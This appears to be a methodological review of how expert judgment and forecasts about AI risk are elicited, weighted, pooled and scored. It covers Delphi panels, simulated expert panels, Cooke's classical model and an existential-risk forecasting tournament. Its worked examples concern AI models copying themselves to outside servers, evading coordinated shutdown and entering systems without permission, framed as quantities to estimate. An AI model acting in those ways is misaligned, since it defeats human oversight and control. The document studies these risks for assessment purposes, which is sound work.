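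Experts rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the following five years. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as the global collapse of democracy. They did this once for "business as usual", with no new AI-specific safeguards, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", meaning cost-effective efforts by companies and governments. In later rounds, they saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers.

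These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Severity (1–5), business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
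| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10% for five risks: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). It was at least 5% for all 24 even with mitigations. Experts also judged that AI users and the wider public were most vulnerable to the risks, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governance bodies had the most responsibility for dealing with them.

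The ranking can't show which of the top five risks is worst, because their severity scores differ by only 0.05 and their intervals overlap heavily. Comparing risks further apart on the list is also hard, because different people rated them. Someone who works on a risk may worry about it more than an outsider, or may know more about it. When everyone could choose their top three concerns from the full list, overreliance on AI ranked eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

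"Catastrophic" can also mean different things for different risks. One expert may have been thinking of a million deaths from a weapon and another of $100 billion in lost wages. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and that a loss of $50 billion falls into a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic". The scale did not cover harm to AI systems, so Saeri and colleagues left the ratings for AI welfare out of their main charts.

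An average of 21% may be far from what a typical expert said. If eight experts say 5% and two say 85%, the average is 21%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts disagreed most sharply about these extreme outcomes. The data are public, so anyone who wants to use one of the figures can check how the answers were spread.

Readers also can't combine the 18 figures into one, because the risks overlap and could share causes. If they were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The team warns that it never asked about the combined chance.

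The team is sometimes not cautious enough about the absolute probabilities. It calls 10% a descriptive reference level in a footnote, and says the averages summarise beliefs rather than real-world frequencies. Yet it also argues that a 10% chance over five years would be intolerable under many risk frameworks. That argument holds only if the 10% is roughly right, and nobody has tested these experts on questions with known answers. The team itself notes that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with good forecasting records do.

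The findings about responsibility are easier to use because they record what a large group of specialists thinks companies and governments ought to do, which doesn't depend on calibration. The list of severe risks is a reasonable starting point for deciding which ones to study more closely. The estimates of how much mitigations would help are vaguer, since each expert had to decide which policies counted as "pragmatic". All the answers predate the events of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face.

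### Language models as simulated experts

Elicitation takes a lot of expert time. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025, cited in some later papers as Barrett et al.) needed 50 estimates from each expert for a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to follow the IDEA protocol. With eight more scenarios to cover, the team also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security specialists, such as a defender and a malware analyst.

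In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. A model that multiplies its inputs compounds these gaps. If the simulated figures for attackers, attempts per attacker and damage per attack are each 30% of the human figures, their product is only 2.7% of the human one. In the full model, the human estimates of the increase in total risk were in some cases more than ten times the simulated ones.

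The simulated experts also sometimes mistakenly estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one limited to an easier task, even though the instructions said the stronger AI could do everything the weaker one could. Human experts made mistakes too. One gave the same answer at every level of AI ability.

Lorenz and Fritz ran whole Delphi studies with language models as both the panel and the mediator. They could not check answers to questions such as how many criminals will use AI, so they first hid one AI agent's score on a set of hacking tests and asked the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. Panels using GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, while averaging the other agents' scores missed by 12 to 20. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and tests, most of the accuracy disappeared, so the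 models were using relevant information and not just patterns in the numbers.

They then compared the simulated panels with three earlier human studies. In one, two human panels estimated how likely hackers were to build malware successfully with AI help, and their estimates differed by 16.6 points on average. GPT-5.1 differed from one of these panels by only 5 points, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. The models were further from the human estimates of how much melting ice sheets would contribute to sea-level rise. For 2050 under high warming, both models' middle estimates were about 65 millimetres, compared with the human figure of 120.

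On the ransomware questions, Opus 4.1 gave higher estimates than the humans of how much AI would increase the number of attackers and attempts, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had given lower ones. A reviewer therefore can't correct for the difference by scaling all simulated answers in the same direction.

Five personas are also much less diverse than five people. In the first round, personas running on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points. A reader who saw only the final round might mistake this for strong agreement. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true test score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the tests.

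Agreement between models and people shows that a model given the same briefing as a panel can often predict what the panel would say, but not that the panel is right. Language models learn from much of the literature the experts have read, so both can make the same mistake, and a simulated panel is not an independent source. The test on hacking scores is better evidence because it has right answers, but predicting one agent's score from those of twenty similar agents is much easier than predicting how criminals will behave.

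Simulated panels are still useful for checking the questions. For one ransomware question, the information sheet listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 from those who do. The question was about the average payment, but most of the simulated experts started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz noticed this in the models' reasoning and reworded the question, after which GPT-5.1's answers came within 6% of the human ones. Organisers could run this test before any human expert sees the questions. They can also rerun a simulated panel when new evidence appears, and save the human experts for the quantities that affect the result most. Because the choice of model can change the answer, organisers should specify the model in the protocol.

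### Signs of a badly run elicitation

Several of these problems are visible in the report of an elicitation, without access to the experts:

- A question has no date, unit or stated conditions, so two people with the same beliefs could answer it differently.
- The report gives best guesses without ranges, or an average without the individual answers.
- It doesn't say how many people the organisers invited, how they found them or what interests the experts had.
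- The experts talked before answering privately, or saw the organisers' own estimate first.
- There are no written reasons, or the reasons don't match the numbers.
- Many experts left between rounds and nobody compared their answers with those of the people who stayed. A panel can seem to converge because the dissenters gave up.
- An expert's answers contradict each other, for example by giving an event a higher chance by 2028 than by 2030, and nobody asked about it.
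- The organisers reworded questions or excluded people after seeing the answers and don't explain why. Hemming and colleagues did both, but they gave their reasons and checked that the exclusions had not substantially changed the group's estimates.
- The headline number of experts includes simulated ones.

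## Scoring experts and pooling their answers with Cooke's classical model

Experts usually disagree even after a well-run elicitation. An analyst can weight their answers equally, but some experts may be much better than others at judging how much they know. In 1988 Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, and two colleagues proposed testing the experts first and giving more weight to those who do well. Cooke's method is called the "classical model" because it borrows from classical hypothesis testing. Analysts have since applied it to many problems, including volcanic eruptions, nuclear accidents and food-borne disease.

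Every expert answers two sets of questions. Target questions are the ones the analyst needs answered, such as how many of 100 self-copied models would survive a coordinated shutdown. Seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For every question, the experts give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. Their ranges on the seed questions should be wide enough to reflect their uncertainty, since they aren't expected to know the exact answers.

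### Scoring an expert

The three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert's quantiles are right, the true answer has a 5% chance of falling in the lowest bin, 45% in each of the two middle bins and 5% in the highest. Over many seed questions, the share of true answers in each bin should be close to these percentages. The calibration score, which Cooke now prefers to call statistical accuracy, measures how well they match.

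Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the full calculation. The analyst starts with the relative information between the observed shares, s, and the expected shares, p:

I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the shares match exactly and grows as they move apart. An empty bin adds nothing. If the expert's quantiles are right and the N seed questions are independent, then 2N × I(s, p) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution. It has 3 degrees of freedom because the four shares sum to 1, so any three determine the fourth. The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that an expert whose quantiles were right would fit at least this badly by chance, so a score near 0 is evidence that the expert's quantiles are wrong.

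Suppose two experts answer ten seed questions. The four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers for expert A, and 3, 2, 2 and 3 for expert B.

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Relative information, I(s, p) | 0.044 | 0.751 |
| 2 × 10 × I(s, p) | 0.89 | 15.01 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information score (explained below) | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Calibration × information | 0.66 | 0.0034 |
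| Share of the weight | 99.5% | 0.5% |

Expert B was badly overconfident. Six of the ten answers fell outside B's 90% ranges, when only about one should have. Two fell outside expert A's ranges, one on each side, which gave A a score of 0.83. That is the highest possible score with ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer in each outer bin.

Calibration alone would let experts do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. Someone whose 90% ranges contained all ten answers, five on each side of the median, would score 0.55. So the analyst also calculates an information score, which measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one. The flat distribution covers all the experts' answers to the question, and the true answer if the analyst has it, plus a margin that is usually 10% at each end. For a percentage, the analyst can simply use 0 to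 100. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that whole range that the expert's four bins take up, then

information = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

On the question about 100 copies, quantiles of 30, 50 and 70 give bins covering 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 of the range and an information score of 0.55. Tightening the quantiles to 40, 50 and 60 raises the score to 1.15. The score also depends on where the median falls within the 90% range. In one of Hanea and Nane's examples, quantiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17. The expert's overall information score is the average over the seed questions.

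### From scores to one distribution

An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, or zero if their calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst then scales the weights to add up to 1. Calibration scores on one panel can differ by factors of thousands, while information scores typically differ by a factor of about three, so the weights nearly always depend mainly on calibration. Expert B therefore gets almost no weight despite giving much narrower ranges, and would get none with a cut-off of 0.05.

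The cut-off exists so that, over many seed questions, experts maximise their expected weight by stating what they really believe. The theory doesn't determine how high to set it. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, describes three options. The analyst can try different cut-offs and keep the one that gives the pooled distribution the best combined score, fix the cut-off at a conventional level such as 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert gets some weight. The first option, called optimisation, often leaves only one or two experts with any weight. Analysts can also recalculate the information score for each question, so that an expert who gives an unusually wide range on one question gets less weight on that question. These "item weights" are the more common choice in practice.

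The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. The analyst spreads each expert's probability evenly between neighbouring quantiles to get a density, f, and then calculates

pooled density at x = w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … + wₙfₙ(x)

Suppose A's quantiles for the number of surviving copies are 5, 20 and 50, and B's are 60, 70 and 80. With the weights from the table, the pooled quantiles are 5, 20 and 55, almost the same as A's. With equal weights they would be 6, 55 and 79.

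A real panel can be just as lopsided. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of the damage done by foreign species that ships had carried into the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 seed questions, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006, before US government agencies published the figures. Their calibration scores ran from 0.45 down to about two in a billion. Two experts received all the weight, one 65% and the other 35%. Their pooled distribution had a calibration score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for an equal-weight average of all nine. The two methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight ranges were on average 34% wider.

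### Performance weights against equal weights

Low calibration scores are common, even among established specialists answering questions about their own fields. Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015 and found that 233 of 320 experts scored below 0.05 (another count of the same data gives 227). About a third scored below 0.0001. Still, about 80% of the panels included at least one expert who scored above 0.05.

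Showing that weighting improves the pooled answer is harder. By Cooke's count, performance weights had the better combined score in 53 of 58 studies when analysts scored the pooled distributions on the same seed questions that set the weights. But this is an easy test, because the analysts chose the weights to do well on those questions. A fairer test would use the target questions, but their answers seldom become known. Researchers later collected them for only two of the 45 studies in the model's first database.

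Researchers therefore hold back some of the seed questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to score the result, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights had a better average combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the two methods were equally good. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights scored better in 42.

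Performance weights did better overall because they produced narrower distributions, which in the earlier 33 studies were about twice as informative as the equal-weighted ones. On the held-back questions in the 49 studies, however, their average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. Colson and Cooke consider this difference small, given that individual scores vary by orders of magnitude, and for many purposes they are probably right. But someone who mainly wants to avoid overconfidence could reasonably choose equal weights based on the same results.

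The combined score is also the model's own measure of success, so a different measure is useful. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani checked which method's median was closer to the truth, and found that performance weights gave the closer median in 74% of 75 million held-back predictions. Those predictions reuse the same few dozen studies in different splits, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

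People who developed the model or work closely with them produced much of this evidence. Cooke is an author of both held-back comparisons, and Mazzuchi worked on one of them and on Eggstaff's analysis. Two other researchers, Lin and Cheng, found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 older studies but no significant difference when they extended the test to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ widely from those of Excalibur, the model's standard software, and that Lin and Cheng didn't report checking their code against it. Eggstaff's code contained some errors, which Colson and Cooke corrected. The data are available to other researchers, so an independent team could settle much of this by repeating the comparison with its own checked code.

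### The critics and the replies

Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, was the first to ask how the model performs on questions that weren't used to set the weights. In 2008 he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest and tested the pooled distribution on the missing question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would do at least that well 21% of the time.

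Cooke replied that removing one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, and illustrated the problem with a coin. One expert says it has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, both experts have the same weight and the pooled chance of tails is 50%. If one tail is removed, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one. The pooled chance of tails then drops to 32%, and the pool is tested on the missing tail. The reverse happens when a head is removed. Over ten tosses, the pool seems about 87 times worse at predicting the results than it was with all the data.

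The bias is real, although it looks large in Cooke's example because the two experts are perfectly matched. Holding back 20% of the questions should cause some of the same bias, so the 26 wins out of 33 may slightly understate the benefit of weighting.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe raised a broader objection in *Risk Analysis* in 2015. They argued that unequal weights are unlikely to help much because it is so hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise. A measure is reliable if the differences it finds between experts reflect more than luck, and valid if those differences also matter for the target questions.

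Cooke and colleagues have a good answer on reliability. They tested the "random expert hypothesis", the idea that experts' scores differ only by luck. For each of the 49 studies, a computer randomly reassigned the panel's real answers to made-up experts and scored them, 1,000 times. If the real experts differed only by luck, their panels should have looked like the shuffled ones. But the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the shuffled panels in 20 of the 49 studies, compared with the two or three studies that luck would produce.

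Cooke and colleagues also estimate that luck might still explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. They get this figure by adding up p-values, which is invalid because a p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. Their main result doesn't depend on this estimate.

So some experts really are better than others, but ten seed questions are too few to rank them finely. Hanea and Nane give an example of two experts with identical 90% ranges on every question. One expert's medians happen to be exactly right on four questions. Because a true answer equal to the median counts as being in the bin below the median, this expert's calibration score is 0.39 and the other's is 0.83. Hanea and Nane warn against treating this as a real difference in calibration, but the weighting formula would still give the expert with the better medians roughly half as much weight. Weights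 can also be unstable. In a panel on melting ice sheets, seven experts had all the weight or none of it depending on which seed questions the analysts held back.

The question of validity is still mostly open, because the shuffled panels were also built from seed questions. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) treats it as a practical choice for whoever commissioned the study. They must decide whether an expert who was overconfident and wrong on the seed questions should have as much influence on the target questions as one who was accurate and informative. If so, the seed questions were badly chosen. This test is sensible, and it is best applied before the elicitation, when nobody knows whom the weights will favour. The subject of the questions also seems to matter, since in an early study experts' performance on general-knowledge questions did not predict how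 well they did in their own field.

Weighting can't make up for a panel on which every expert does badly. In a study of how radioactive material moves through soil, the best of the four experts and both pooled distributions had calibration scores of about 0.0001. Hanea and Nane advise using equal weights in such cases, because performance weighting may give all the weight to the least bad expert.

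### Simpler ways to pool

Many elicitations have no seed questions, so the analyst needs a simpler rule. These are the results of three rules for experts A and B on the number of surviving copies:

| Rule | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical model's weights | 5 | 20 | 55 |
| Equal-weight average of the distributions | 6 | 55 | 79 |
| Average of the quantiles | 33 | 45 | 65 |

Averaging the quantiles is the easiest method, since it takes only a spreadsheet, but it can produce a range that nobody on the panel believes. In this example, it gives a 90% chance that the number is between 33 and 65, while A gives that range about a 28% chance and B about 25%. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler have defended quantile averaging because averaging distributions can make the pooled range too wide. However, the quantile averages had calibration scores below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies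 after 2006, while the lowest score for an equal-weight average of the distributions was 0.04. An analyst without seed questions should average the distributions.

Taking the median of the experts' quantiles limits the influence of outliers. Colson and Cooke, summarizing work by Hora and colleagues, report that the median performs well when the experts are well calibrated and independent, but that the mean does better when they aren't. Since most experts are poorly calibrated, the mean is usually the safer way to combine their distributions.

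For a yes-or-no event, each expert gives a single probability. Suppose five experts put the chance at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 12.6% and the median is 2%. A third option, the geometric mean of the odds, gives 2.9%. To calculate it, the analyst converts each probability to odds (10% becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability.

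The expert who said 50% accounts for most of the mean. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to extreme answers at both ends. If the lowest expert says one in a million instead of 0.1%, the mean and median stay practically the same, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 0.7%. An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that if all the experts update on the same new evidence, the analyst gets the same result by pooling before or after the update, which isn't true of the mean. None of the three is right for every panel, so the analyst should choose one in the protocol.

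Experts could also weight each other, which would require no seed questions. Colson and Cooke cite a review of six panels in which experts' ratings of each other correlated with years of experience and publication record, but not with performance. Weights based on how often other scientists cite an expert also performed poorly.

### What the model would need for AI risk

No study of AI risk seems to have used the full model. None of the 58 studies that Cooke lists for 2006 to 2021 appears to be about AI, and the Delphi study of 272 AI experts had no seed questions.

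In its usual form, the model works only for quantities, such as the number of copies of an AI that survive a shutdown, the hours until a developer notices an escaped agent, or the cost of an attack. It can't handle a yes-or-no target question such as "Will humanity lose control of AI this century?" Cooke also proposed a version for yes-or-no events, but it requires many more seed questions, Excalibur doesn't include it, and analysts have rarely used it.

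Analysts would also need good seed questions. Hanea and Nane consider predictions from the experts' own field the best kind, followed by existing but unpublished results from that field and predictions from a neighbouring one. They recommend at least 15 seed questions for a one-day workshop with up to 35 target questions. For the question about surviving copies, some of the seed questions might be:

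| Seed question | Source of the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| In 200 runs of an unpublished test, how often did a given model copy itself to an outside server? | The institute that ran the test | Some experts may have heard the result |
| How many hours did the typical malicious server stay online after the first complaint last year? | A hosting company's private records | Ordinary criminals ran these servers, not AI |
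| In how many new incidents next quarter will developers report that an agent entered an outside system without permission? | Public disclosures, counted by a fixed rule | Depends on what companies choose to disclose |
| What will be the highest score on a given hacking benchmark in three months? | The benchmark's public results | Says little about shutdowns |

The second question is probably the most useful, because both it and the target question require an expert to think about how hosting companies respond. Benchmark scores are the easiest to collect, but a panel that relied on them could give most of the weight to people who are good at predicting benchmarks. The hidden hacking scores that Lorenz and Fritz used to test their simulated panels would also make reasonable seed questions for humans.

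The panel should exclude anyone who helped write the seed questions or who works where the answers are kept. If the answers already exist, a facilitator should be present while the experts respond, so that nobody looks them up, as some experts did in the aircraft study.

AI seed questions can also easily violate the assumption of independence. Suppose all ten are about benchmark scores next quarter, and a developer releases an unexpectedly strong model. All ten true scores might then fall between one expert's medians and her 95% quantiles. Every true score is inside her 90% range, but her calibration score is only about 0.001, because the formula treats one surprise as ten separate mistakes. Another expert might score well just because he guessed that one release correctly. Analysts should therefore mix questions about tests, incidents, response times and costs, and include only a few that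 depend on the same event.

Experts who answer good seed questions well may still be poor at predicting catastrophic outcomes. An expert can predict next quarter's benchmark scores by extending a trend, but a catastrophe might depend on the trend breaking, or on how governments behave in a situation they have never faced. Seed questions also provide little evidence of how well experts judge extreme probabilities. If a perfectly calibrated expert answers ten questions, on average only 0.5 true answers would fall above her 95% quantile, so we can't tell from her score whether she can distinguish a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

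A catastrophe may require several safeguards to fail together, so experts estimating its probability also have to judge how strongly one failure depends on another. Hanea and Nane mention a couple of studies in which experts who were better at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. Weighting experts by how well they give quantiles could therefore favour the wrong people for judging dependence.

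A very low seed score is still a reason to doubt an expert's answers about catastrophes, because someone who is badly overconfident about everything anyone can check is probably overconfident about catastrophes too. A high score is a much weaker reason for trust. Cooke and Goossens accept this limit and say that analysts who can't find relevant seed questions should give up on a performance-based consensus and aim for something else, such as a survey of the range of expert opinion. For an AI risk assessment, it makes sense to use the model for measurable inputs, such as response times and survival rates, and to publish the equal-weight result beside the weighted one. The experts' probabilities of catastrophe should stay unweighted, with every individual answer shown.

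## Judging forecasts before they enter a review

An analyst who runs an elicitation writes the questions and can test the experts, but a reviewer usually receives a forecast after somebody else has chosen the wording and the forecasters. The forecast may be years old, and the forecasters may no longer believe the probability they gave. Reviewers need to work out how far to rely on it before they combine it with other evidence.

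### What to record

A bare probability is nearly impossible to judge. Reviewers should extract eight things along with it, shown here for an invented forecast about a model that copies itself:

| What to record | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exact question | Will a developer publicly confirm that one of its models copied itself to an outside server? | Does it match the review's own question? |
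| Settlement rule | The organisers look for a statement on the developer's website | Could two people apply the rule and reach different answers? |
| Date made | 3 March 2026 | What has happened since then? |
| Horizon | 31 December 2028 | Do the forecasters have a record over periods this long? |
| Forecasters | 40 people with good records, out of 60 who started | How did the organisers choose them, and who dropped out? |
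| Incentives | A cash prize for accuracy | Does a forecaster do best by stating what she believes? |
| Spread | Median 15%, with half the answers between 5% and 30% | Does the median hide two opposed groups? |
| Reasons | A page of written arguments from each team | Do they rest on evidence that the review already counts? |

The settlement rule is easy to skip, but it can change the answer. Suppose a question asks whether AI will solve a famous maths problem by the end of the year, and a computer-checked proof appears online in November. The answer is yes if a checked proof is enough, but no if the rule also requires journal publication and that comes after the deadline.

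### Scoring a forecast once the outcome is known

Scores let reviewers compare forecasters on past questions. Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, proposed the best-known one in 1950. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The main alternative is the logarithmic score:

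log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Zero is again perfect, but there is no upper limit.

Both are "proper" scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. If she says 10% to sound decisive, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.1² = 0.25, which is worse. A prize for being on the right side of 50% lacks this property, because she would do equally well by saying 30% or 1%.

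In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict events, ran a forecasting tournament. The participants included experts on the subjects in question and superforecasters, who are generalists selected for their excellent records in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

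| | Superforecasters | Experts | Someone who says 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 2.3% | 8.6% | 50% |
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 | 0.25 |
| Brier score if AI had failed | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Log score | 3.77 | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| Log score if AI had failed | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.69 |

Both groups did much worse than someone who knew nothing and said 50%. The experts did better than the superforecasters because they gave the result 3.7 times as much probability. (The gap between the two log scores, 1.32, is the natural logarithm of 3.7.)

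The choice of score matters most for rare events. If a disaster happens, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance has a Brier score of 0.980, and one who gave it 0.01% has nearly the same score, 0.9998. Their log scores are 4.6 and 9.2. The log score is therefore better for comparing people who disagree about very small probabilities. But anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens gets an infinite log score, however good the rest of their record is.

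Events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen, so one miss is weak evidence against a forecaster. But the same people also underestimated how well AI would do on three other tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, and experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. The four results aren't independent, since better language models raise every score at once. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500. It is fairer to say that both groups made one large mistake about the pace of AI, and that the superforecasters' was larger.

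### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The olympiad question was one of 172 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and covered AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. The organisers wanted to find out whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people's accuracy on short-run questions is linked to their beliefs about long-run risks.

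There were 169 participants, but sources differ on how many were experts. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The same summary lists answers from 88 superforecasters, which is more than 80, so the two figures are probably swapped. About 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in teams that mixed the two, and finally saw another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts throughout, and the organisers gave prizes for good written reasons.

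The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for accuracy, so they used reciprocal scoring for questions beyond 2030. Besides giving their own forecasts, participants predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more for coming close. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, had tested the method on questions whose outcomes they could check. Forecasters randomly assigned to it were as accurate as those scored on the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a control group. This is decent support for using the method on similar questions. An obvious weakness for questions about the distant future is that participants can earn a perfect score by predicting a mistake that everyone shares.

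These are the median forecasts for AI:

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

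In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. The relative gap was larger for extinction caused by AI, where the experts' probability was about eight times the superforecasters' for 2100 and 200 times for 2030.

Some decisions don't depend on which group is right. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A reviewer advising a funder could use that result without settling whether the risk is 3% or 0.38%, but a regulator deciding whether the risk is tolerable would have to settle that question first.

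### Why neither side moved

Neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion, with money on offer for persuasive arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, it reports that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

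A more charitable explanation of that pattern is that two people can agree about AI progress over the next three years and still disagree about what happens once AI systems are far more capable than people. Their short-run forecasts would be similar even if both were reasoning carefully.

The format may also have made it harder for the groups to agree. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time he had forgotten the question, and said his dozen teammates were mostly anonymous usernames. Another thought written comment threads were unsuited to such complicated disagreements. Commenters also pointed to the dropout rates, which were 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. This kind of discussion failed to bring the groups closer to agreement in the tournament, but a few long conversations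 might have worked better.

The dropout rates also affect how well the experts' forecasts represent the views of other experts. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, whose movement has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who already worry about extinction may be more willing to spend four months forecasting it. The organisers cautioned that the people who signed up were not a representative sample of experts.

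The answer format can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, people who answered questions about extinction in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An institute employee thought the effect would be weaker for the tournament's participants, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. He is probably right, but even a much weaker effect could change a forecast tenfold. Reviewers should record whether forecasters answered in odds or percentages, and which examples they saw first.

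Reciprocal scoring results are a weak basis for breaking the tie. The top fifth of the AI experts on this measure put extinction by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

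### What the settled questions showed

The institute published results for the first 38 settled questions in September 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

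The groups were equally accurate overall partly because experts were closer on AI but further off on green technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert $3.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts 0.60 million, but the real figure was 0.01 million. In these examples, experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. A reviewer could reasonably give the experts somewhat more weight on AI capabilities, but should not automatically do the same on extinction.

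Individual forecasters in neither group beat either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change or to extend the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

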